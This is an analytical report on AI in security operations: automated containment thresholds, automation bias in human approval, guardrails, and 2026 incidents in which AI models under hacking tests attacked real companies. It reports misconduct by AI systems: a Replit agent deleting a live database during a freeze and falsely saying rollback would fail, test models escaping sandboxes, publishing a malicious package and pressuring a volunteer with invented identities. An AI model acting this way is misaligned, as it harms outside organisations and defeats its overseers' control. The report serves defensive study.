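The queue of software flaws moves more slowly, but it grew sharply in 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC NZ, says the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. Restricting one model won't stop the increase. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, points to similar systems from OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group, and says the ability to find flaws will probably spread.

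AI is finding software flaws faster than people are fixing them. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, and counted 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, the people who look after each program (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). On those numbers, maintainers have fixed about 4%. VulnCheck's review is critical, and the true position may be somewhat better, because some reports may be recent and some repairs may not have reached the ledger. Still, someone has to reproduce each flaw, write or check a repair, and make sure it doesn't break anything else, and many open-source projects have only a few volunteers to do this.

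Every organisation that uses the software then has its own queue of patches to test and install. It can be selective, because Clubic reports that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed steady, so roughly 1,400 of the 100,000 would matter in practice. But it is hard to identify those flaws in time. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that on average attackers start a week before there is a patch to install.

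That is why NCSC NZ's *frontier ai managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* tells organisations to assume that intruders will get in and to put fewer systems on the internet. Putting fewer systems online also shortens the queue, because a flaw in a server that outsiders can't reach is usually less urgent.

Volume is a weaker argument for removing human approval from patching than from alerts. Most flaws in the queue do no harm while they wait, and a bad patch can break the payment server for everyone. People can keep control of patching if they rank the work well, have tested ways to undo a patch, and pre-approve the routine updates that make up most of the list. For the few flaws that attackers are already using, a company may do better to disconnect the affected service until it has a patch it trusts.

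### When software should act before review

For alerts that people can't review in time, somebody has to decide how sure the software must be before it acts. Let q be the probability that an alert is a real attack, W the cost of a wrongful action, and D the extra loss if the attack is real and the software waits for a person. Acting at once costs (1 − q) × W on average, and waiting costs q × D. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

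q > W / (D + W)

This is the earlier cost comparison for human approval, rearranged, with a reviewer who never makes a mistake.

For the accounts laptop, W might be $2,000 (a lost afternoon and some of the help desk's time) and D might be $200,000, so the threshold is 2,000 / 202,000, or about 1%. For a central login server, which checks everyone's password, W might be $500,000 and D might be $2,000,000, so the threshold is 20%. These amounts are invented, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of W to D, so an organisation can use the rule with rough estimates.

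A 1% threshold is lower than most people would guess. In the earlier triage example, about 1% of the alerts that the model labelled as attacks were real, which is almost exactly the laptop's threshold. At that level, the company isolates about a hundred harmless laptops, at a total cost of $200,000, to avoid one $200,000 loss. The company breaks even according to the formula, but few companies would tolerate so many wrongful isolations. This suggests that $2,000 understates the cost of each one once employees stop trusting the system.

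D is also easy to overstate, because it covers only the loss due to waiting. Suppose an analyst would look within five minutes, and only one intruder in ten moves beyond the laptop in that time. D then falls to $20,000 and the threshold rises to about 9%. With a four-hour queue, D rises back towards $200,000. The rule therefore lets the software act on weaker evidence when the analysts are furthest behind. That makes sense for each alert, but every wrongful isolation adds another case to the same analysts' queue.

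The rule also needs a true probability, and a detector's confidence score may not be one. If a detector reports 25% when the true probability is 10%, the error hardly matters for a laptop, because both figures are far above the threshold. But it reverses the decision for the login server, where at 10% acting costs $450,000 on average and waiting costs $200,000.

A more serious failure occurs when one error affects every machine at once, as has happened with faulty updates. In the earlier example of a harmless program on 3,000 laptops, a faulty update might make the security software estimate a 2% chance that the program is malware. That is above the 1% threshold, so the software would isolate every laptop, and the lost afternoons alone would cost $6 million.

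The rule works here if someone applies it to the whole batch. W for all 3,000 laptops might be $10 million, including the orders the company couldn't take, and D might be $20 million if malware is on every machine. The threshold for the batch is then 33%, and a 2% suspicion is far below it. A cap on simultaneous isolations is a cruder way to get the same result, but it doesn't require the software to detect that its alerts share a cause.

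Attackers who provoke false positives are harder to deal with, because they can change q, which the formula treats as independent of what they do. At a 1% threshold, a slightly suspicious event is enough to trigger an isolation, and fifty provoked isolations a day would cost the company $100,000 a day. The company may then learn that this kind of alert is nearly always false, so its estimate of q drops below the threshold and the software stops reacting, even when the attacker uses the same technique in a real attack.

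It helps to require more certainty before acting on signals that outsiders can easily fake, such as failed logins, than on signals that only someone already inside can produce, such as copying LSASS's memory. An intruder who controls a laptop can still deliberately trigger its isolation, but usually gains little from this.

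## Whether people catch the system's mistakes

The rule for when software should act before review assumed that reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only half, requiring approval is worthwhile only when a mistaken action does at least 198 times as much harm as the delay, up from 99 times. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the share of mistakes that reviewers caught (c) ranged from about 5% to 76%, depending on who was reviewing, what they could see and how many requests they had already answered.

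### Why people stop checking

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as commission (following incorrect advice) and omission (missing a problem that the tool didn't flag). An analyst makes an error of commission by isolating a laptop in the accounts department because the software mistook a technician's diagnostic tool for an attack. An analyst who misses a real intruder because the software raised no alert makes an error of omission. Omission is probably worse for a security operations centre, because a missed intruder may go unreported, whereas the owner of a wrongly isolated laptop will call the help desk.

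The usual reference is Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of experiments on people supervising automated systems. As Ghanem summarises it, automation bias affects experts as well as novices and resists training and instruction. People become less vigilant when the automation is consistently right, and recover their vigilance when its reliability varies. This is a problem for buyers of security software, because a more accurate product makes its remaining mistakes harder to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the same bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

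Loss of skill is a slower problem. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is an essay about industrial plants and contains no measurements, but its argument fits a SOC well. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, which require skills that people maintain only by doing the routine work. A Tier 1 analyst learns what a normal logon looks like by closing hundreds of harmless alerts. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared the loss of skill to people forgetting how to read paper maps, and expected SOCs to end up with staff who can't work without the model.

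Language models also remove a cue that helps people spot mistakes. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that colleagues who are out of their depth tend to hedge or say they don't know, while a model writes with much the same fluency whether or not it has good grounds. The practitioners in Thurner's study attributed over-reliance to this fluency, and also to tiredness, time pressure and feeling less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. They rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks, and a few admitted that they don't always verify the output. A SOC manager said the habit forms when the model works, somebody skips a review because that is easier, and then they skip the next one.

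### Security analysts with wrong advice

The best evidence on security analysts comes from a Microsoft trial. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 outside analysts and gave each 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Fifty-two analysts worked without AI. Another 56 saw verdicts and short justifications from Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent. Bono told them that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%. The remaining 59 got the emails in the agent's order of priority, with no mention of AI.

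The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by changing its verdict and attaching a justification that suited the email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the reasoning the agent had given for a genuine one. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email labeled malicious and one malicious email labeled harmless.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, with agent | Analysts wrong, without AI |
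|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Right | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Right | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Wrong | 46% | 17% |

The error that Thurner's practitioners feared most, a wrong "not malicious" verdict, nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect, and Bono concludes that analysts weren't rubber-stamping them. The trial gives some support to the many practitioners in Thurner who wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. However, analysts misjudged about half of the emails that the agent wrongly called malicious, whether or not they saw its verdict, and more false alarms mean a longer queue.

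Trusting the agent was reasonable. In a queue of 25 emails, its correct verdicts on the 19 harmless ones spared each analyst about four false alarms, while its one wrong "not malicious" verdict led each analyst to miss an average of 0.29 more attacks. That is roughly 14 false alarms avoided for each additional attack missed. Analysts also caught slightly more of the malicious emails that the agent got right. If that difference isn't due to chance, it nearly offsets the extra misses.

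Microsoft's product goes further and closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono defends this on the grounds that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts, and attributes most of the agent's productivity gain (up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute of analyst time) to closing these emails automatically. But analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had called harmless. If the agent finds 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, the team stops about 70% of attacks. Reviewing the emails the agent called harmless would raise this to about 81%. With an agent that finds 99% of attacks, the same review would add only half a percentage point, so a SOC needs to know its agent's miss rate before it stops reviewing those emails.

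The trial has limits. Bono works for Microsoft, the pay rewarded speed as well as accuracy, and one short session can't show what happens to vigilance over months. It also covers only phishing emails, not containment.

There is little else to compare it with. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found that only a small subset had tested a system in live operations. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls studies of how trust signals affect analysts' decisions "scant". *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested its alert-investigation assistant on non-experts and left experiments with SOC analysts for later. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) tested four kinds of AI explanation on alert triage. One of its measures is how often participants changed their minds after reading an explanation, but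 that alone doesn't show whether they corrected a mistake or made a new one.

Studies outside security suggest the bias may not always be this strong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. This makes Bono's result surprising, because the participants were working analysts doing familiar work.

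*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US public with participants at the West Point military academy. People gave their own answer to an identification task, then saw the AI's and could switch. The public wrongly switched to the AI's answer 9.0% of the time and the West Point group 3.9%, while both groups rejected good advice about 45% of the time. If analysts behave like this, a SOC should worry more about staff ignoring correct warnings than accepting wrong ones. But these participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and analysts usually see the AI's verdict first.

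### How often people approve an agent's requests

The largest body of data on approvals comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rates don't prove that people weren't reading the requests. Users did reject 39% of the agent's plans, but they may have preferred another approach rather than thought the plan was dangerous.

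Anthropic's experiment is more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With a catch rate (c) of 13.6%, requiring approval in the earlier example is worthwhile only if a mistaken action does at least about 728 times as much harm as the delay.

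The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a SOC analyst would. Anthropic was also arguing for the automated check that was about to replace the prompts. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

Two smaller experiments found higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one unsafe request, an agent asked to send an auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices, though the user had allowed it to send only summary totals. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt caught 45% of the unsafe requests. That is a much higher share than Anthropic's testers caught, perhaps partly because unsafe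 requests were so common that people kept looking for them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve or reject each action let through 40% of those seven, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since the actions included buying $12 travel insurance and calling the airport to confirm a flight.

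Yan also found that people who set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who were asked to approve every action. The rule-setters had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. An action envelope that refers every hard case to an approver is therefore still subject to the approver's weaknesses. These were lay people writing four broad rules, though, and a SOC's accountable owner should be able to write better ones.

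Reports of real damage show how user approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a routine-looking command that ran a script without showing what the script did. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time.

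Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They may simply be moving from in the loop to on the loop. That could be a better use of attention than answering every prompt, provided that a dangerous step takes long enough for them to interrupt it.

### What a reviewer needs

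Ghanem lists seven conditions that a human review must meet before it counts as oversight, each with an indicator that an organisation can measure.

| Condition | Requirement | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and practises it | Unaided catch rate on planted faults |
| Time | The decision can wait as long as a competent reviewer needs | Median review time against time available; queue length |
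| Information | The reviewer sees the evidence, its origin, the machine's uncertainty and the envelope | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement before verdict | The reviewer records a view before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | The reviewer meets planted faults and varying reliability | Catch rate over time; override rate against the machine's error rate |
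| Independence | The reviewer doesn't belong to the team that builds or runs the model | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Halt authority | The reviewer has a tested way to stop the system before the harm is done | Time to halt in exercises; logged drills |

Suppose a reviewer approves 200 actions a day, the system is wrong 2% of the time, and the reviewer overrides nothing in 30 days. The reviewer has approved 6,000 actions, including about 120 errors. Luck cannot explain that record, so the organisation has an approval step that does not catch mistakes. This was predictable from the workload. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can do 48 in an eight-hour day, so a reviewer assigned 200 does not have enough time to check them all properly.

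An override rate of zero is strong evidence that a reviewer is missing errors, but a healthy rate is weaker evidence that the reviewer is catching them. Hossain's volunteers, using the ordinary prompt, refused 45% of the unsafe requests but also about 8% of the legitimate ones. A reviewer who refused at the same rates would reject about 540 of the 6,000 actions and would look strict, because only 120 are errors. About 490 of those refusals would be wrong, and 66 errors would still get through. To detect this, the organisation has to check whether the reviewer refused the right actions, either by planting faults or by having somebody else judge a sample.

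### Approving everything or auditing a sample

Ghanem's prediction that sampled audits beat approval at high volume can be tested with simple arithmetic. The share of all errors that an audit finds is the share of actions examined multiplied by the auditor's catch rate, so auditing 10% of actions with a 90% catch rate finds 9% of errors. Such an audit beats approval only if the approver catches less than 9% of errors.

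The experiments suggest how large a sample would match an approver. The last column again assumes an auditor who catches 90%.

| Reviewers | Approver's catch rate | Share of actions to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 6% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 15% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | 50% |
| Bono's analysts, wrong "not malicious" verdicts | 54% | 60% |
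| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | 66% |

A 10% audit catches more errors than approvers do only when the approvers are tired, so which method works better depends on how many requests an approver gets each day. As a rough model, suppose an approver catches 17% of errors in the first 50 requests of the day and 5% after that, as Anthropic's testers did. The approver then catches an average of 11% over 100 requests, which is more than the audit catches, and 8% over 200, which is less. The two methods break even at 150 requests. Ghanem's prediction is therefore plausible for an approver with 200 requests a day and probably wrong for one with ten. Nobody has yet compared the two methods in a SOC.

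The 90% is also generous. Even Bono's analysts who worked without AI caught only 83% of the planted phishing emails, and an auditor who reads the system's justification first may do no better than the 54% in the table. At that rate, a 10% audit would find about 5% of errors.

Finding an error late, as the audit does, is also worth less than preventing it. If undoing a mistaken action recovers half the harm, finding 9% of errors is worth as much as preventing 4.5%. But even when nobody can undo the action, an audit can reveal a recurring fault. If one bad detection rule causes 30 wrongful isolations, an audit with a 9% chance of finding each has a 94% chance of finding at least one, and fixing the rule prevents the next 30. An approver who refuses a request can also report the rule, but has the next request to review.

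Attackers can also exploit an approver's fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When a cautious system refers 88% of harmless actions to this reviewer, an attacker who sends 50 harmless actions before a malicious one gets it approved 40% of the time. When the system refers only 26% of harmless actions, the attack fails until the attacker sends about 100 of them first. These results follow from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, in which the reviewer's initial reliability is far too high if Anthropic's testers are any guide. Still, it seems right that each unnecessary request uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a dangerous one.

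### Remedies and their evidence

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer has the best experimental support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. Analysed together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but they didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

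Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* also answered first and rarely switched to a wrong answer, which fits this result. No one has tested whether the method works for alert triage. An analyst who investigates before seeing the verdict would also spend the ten minutes that the tool was meant to save. A SOC could use the method only for alerts on servers and a random sample of other alerts.

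Better prompts also help. When Hossain and colleagues added the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, volunteers let through 32.5% of the unsafe requests instead of 55%. Rearranging the same facts to show what the action would lead to lowered this to 24%, though the further drop could be due to chance. Decisions took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task, but can otherwise increase it. A security engineer in Thurner's study noticed that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, which is how Bono's planted mistakes worked.

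Telling people to be careful is easy but probably a weak safeguard. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, researchers briefed analysts on their assistant's limitations and told them to treat its output as support for a decision. They also offered it only to experienced analysts and made its use voluntary. Restricting it to people who can already do the work seems the stronger safeguard, given what Parasuraman and Manzey found about instructions.

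Planted faults measure vigilance directly, and may also help to maintain it by making errors less rare. The second benefit is inferred from older automation research, and none of the recent experiments tested it. Twenty planted faults are too few to show that a reviewer catches less than 9% of them, because a reviewer who does catch 9% will miss all 20 about 15% of the time. Reaching that conclusion with 95% confidence takes 32 straight misses, and planting one or two faults a day would provide enough faults in a month. The software must also not carry out a planted request that somebody approves. In Anthropic's test, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it had no effect.

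Ghanem relies on Bainbridge's argument to support scheduled practice without the tool. One result from Bono's trial may also support it. Analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their seniors did, which Bono thinks is because junior staff spend more of their time on reported phishing. If so, recent practice at a task can matter more than years in the job, and a senior analyst who now only approves the agent's verdicts may catch fewer of its mistakes than the junior analyst whose work it took over.

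## Whether technical limits hold

Guardrails are technical limits on what a system can do, such as firewall rules. Much of their appeal is that repetition doesn't weaken them, whereas a person who has answered fifty approval requests checks the next one less carefully. But each guardrail stops only some failures, and only if somebody has set it up properly and tested it. In the summer of 2026, three AI companies admitted that models under test had broken into other companies' computers, in each case because a test network had an internet connection it shouldn't have had.

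### What each guardrail stops

Most of these limits are older than AI security software. The table applies nine of them to an agent that can isolate laptops, lock accounts and install patches.

| Guardrail | How it works | Failure it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent's account has only the permissions its task requires | An agent that isolates laptops also deletes logs | Misuse of the permissions it does need |
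| List of permitted actions | A separate program refuses any command not on the list | The agent improvises a step nobody considered | A listed action against the wrong target |
| Protected assets | The program refuses to act on certain machines and accounts | The payment server goes offline | An intruder on a protected machine |
| Confidence threshold | The software acts only above a set score | Action on weak evidence | Confident mistakes |
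| Cap on actions per hour | Further actions wait for a person | One error repeats across the company | Mistakes below the cap |
| Automatic expiry | A block or isolation ends after a set time | A mistake lasts because nobody notices it | Harm before the expiry; an intruder who waits |
| Staged release with rollback | A change goes to a few machines first, and staff can withdraw it | A bad patch reaches every machine | Faults that are rare or slow to appear |
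| Sandbox | The agent runs in an isolated environment that connects only to chosen systems | The agent reaches systems outside its task | Anything the sandbox leaves open, and flaws in the sandbox |
| External shutdown | Someone outside the agent cuts off its processes and connections | An agent keeps going after it has gone wrong | Harm before anyone stops it |

These limits would be useless if the agent could switch them off, so a separate program has to enforce them. To isolate the laptop in the accounts department, for example, the agent sends a request to this program, which checks that isolation is on the list, that the laptop isn't protected, that the score is above the threshold and that the hourly cap hasn't been reached. The program then isolates the laptop with its own credentials and starts the timer for its release. The agent never holds those credentials, so it can't skip the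 checks. The NCSC recommends something similar in its interim advice on agents, published on 20 August 2026. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency suggests having a proxy add credentials to an agent's requests without exposing them to the agent.

Some settings interact, such as the cap on isolations per hour and the length of each isolation. Under a cap of ten an hour, a faulty detector can have 80 laptops off the network at once if each isolation lasts eight hours, but only about ten if each lasts one hour. An administrator who chooses the two numbers separately may not notice this.

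A confidence threshold gives less protection than it appears to, because the score usually comes from the same model that makes the mistakes. If a detector has learned to treat a technician's diagnostic tool as malware, it may give that verdict a score of 99%. Raising the threshold to 95% would filter out less certain verdicts but not this one.

Staged release can also miss faults. Suppose a new detection rule goes first to 30 of a company's 3,000 laptops, chosen at random, and it breaks only the 15 laptops that have an unusual driver. The chance that the first group includes at least one of those 15 is about 14%. With a first group of 300, it rises to about 79%. Choosing the first group to cover every known configuration would do better than either, and the only extra work would be keeping the inventory accurate. Rollback can also fail, because a machine that no longer starts can't download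 the repair, as happened in some outages caused by security updates.

### The limits on one real product

Microsoft Defender's attack disruption combines several of these guardrails: a short list of actions, a precision of at least 99%, exemptions for chosen device groups, a time limit on isolation, and an undo for every action. The 99% figure limits mistakes less tightly than the other settings because it describes the product's overall record, and errors may not be spread evenly across customers. If the software cut off 10,000 users and machines, 100 of them wrongly, half of those mistakes could fall on one company with unusual administration tools. Each customer's own protection comes from the exemptions and the undo button. Undo works only if an analyst can still sign in, so a company should rehearse it with the analyst's own account among those disabled.

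### Instructions and barriers

An agent that has been told not to do something can still do it unless a barrier stops it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. By his account, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It also told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but the rollback worked.

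The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced safeguards, chiefly the automatic separation of the development database from the live one. With that separation, the same mistake would have destroyed only a test copy. Replit also promised easier restoration from backups and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

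One user's experience is weak evidence of how often agents ignore instructions. Anthropic has better evidence from an assessment, published in September 2026, of incidents in which its Claude models attacked real companies during tests. Its researchers replayed one such run, by Claude Mythos 5, from points just before harmful actions. In some replays, they added a message telling the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope.

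| Model turns between the reminder and the replay | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, and the original run lasted 1,881 actions. These percentages come from one unusual run by a model that was already misbehaving, so they don't predict what a security operations centre would see. But they suggest that giving an agent an instruction at the start of a long investigation is a poor substitute for withholding a permission. Turner reports a related NCSC warning that an agent on a long task may lose important constraints when software compresses the earlier part of its record to save space. The agency suggests repeating critical instructions and backing them with technical controls.

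Hostile text in the material an agent reads, including security logs, can also steer it away from its instructions.

Instructions are still worth writing, since no permission system can express everything an owner wants. However, a company should assume that the agent will sometimes disregard its instructions, and consider what the agent could then do with its access.

### Tests that reached real companies

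AI developers measure hacking ability with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. Irregular, a security company, builds and runs these exercises for several developers. In the tests that went wrong at Anthropic, Claude was using machines connected to the internet, although its prompt described a simulation with no internet access.

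Nobody at either company knew this until OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic halted its hacking tests and began searching its records. By the next day it had found three cases in 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

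In one case, the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found the real company online, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. To get an account there, the model took a long detour that included looking for ways to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. PyPI's own defences removed the package after about an hour.

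The third case involved an internal research model, which couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. When Anthropic later replayed that run too, the model continued the attack in most of the replays, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

A fourth case came to light in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after finding no way to abort its task. Anthropic's first search had missed the batch of records containing this case. Staff found the batch while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and is now investigating all four cases. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious.

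Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey report for Reuters that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. They add that the news site The Information had named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it altered the victim's internal systems. In September, Google confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the models reportedly took no information. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes this case, too, to a misconfiguration by the testing partner.

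### Why nobody noticed

According to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company doesn't exist, but this time they overlooked a little-known real domain. The instructions also gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, and nearly every run stayed there. The attacks on outsiders happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, so ordinary monitoring software flags most of what a model is supposed to do. Picking out the attacks on outsiders is therefore the same triage problem the SOC faces, at about the same proportion of one in 10,000.

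The two companies describe the extent of the fault differently. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Irregular has an interest in presenting the fault as narrow. Anthropic's account is more detailed, and the company admits that several checks on its side could have caught the problem.

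Other limits were missing besides a closed connection. The models' prompts did not list which systems were off limits, nobody had verified that the network was sealed, and no software was monitoring the runs live. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in its public products, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration of the test environment.

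Two other incidents help show which limits matter. In July, AISI deliberately gave models internet access for a hacking test. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst sequence, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project, but the volunteer refused. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the sandbox was sealed and the models had to break out of it.

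| Incident | Limit that was missing or failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Sealed network; a way to abort | Anthropic found it in August, seven months later |
| Anthropic, the other three models | Sealed network; stated scope; live monitoring | Anthropic found them on 24 July; the earliest dated from April |
| Meta | Sealed network | Meta confirmed it on 5 August, after a press report |
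| Google | Sealed network | Google confirmed it in September, four months later, after a press report |
| AISI | Restrictions on internet use; live monitoring | AISI's security team saw unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began |
| OpenAI | The sandbox had an unknown flaw | Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion itself, according to ComplexDiscovery |

Most of these limits were simply missing, and basic precautions would have put them in place. That is encouraging for ordinary companies, which can check whether a network is sealed without knowing much about AI. The OpenAI case is less encouraging because a sandbox is also software, and models that find flaws in other people's programs can also find them in the sandbox that confines them.

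### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused its hacking tests while it added more safeguards. According to Anthropic, a new classifier checks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it stops that action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk internal tests to more strongly isolated environments.

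Outside testers who use Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual safeguards must now verify before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor runs as they happen. They must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a factual claim, and when it turned out to be false, it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

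Irregular disabled the faulty scenario, began expanding its manual review of model behaviour, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck invented names before each run, since somebody may register a matching domain after the scenario is written. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective. AISI is adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and will require a justification each time a test has internet access. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A SOC could make the same mistake by leaving existing permissions in place when its vendor replaces the model.

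### Anthropic's assessment of its models

In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also found that the models were reckless, meaning that they were willing to do harm to finish a task.

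The main evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, without the rest of the record, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the run, the model had clearly described only 1% as real. In another experiment, the researchers added signs that the systems were real just before the model committed itself to publishing the package. The model then acknowledged that the systems might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. It gave up that route to publishing only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

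Supervising an agent by reading its explanations can fail. An analyst who read Mythos 5's stated reasoning would have found repeated assurances that no real system was at risk. Blocking outgoing connections would have worked whatever the model wrote.

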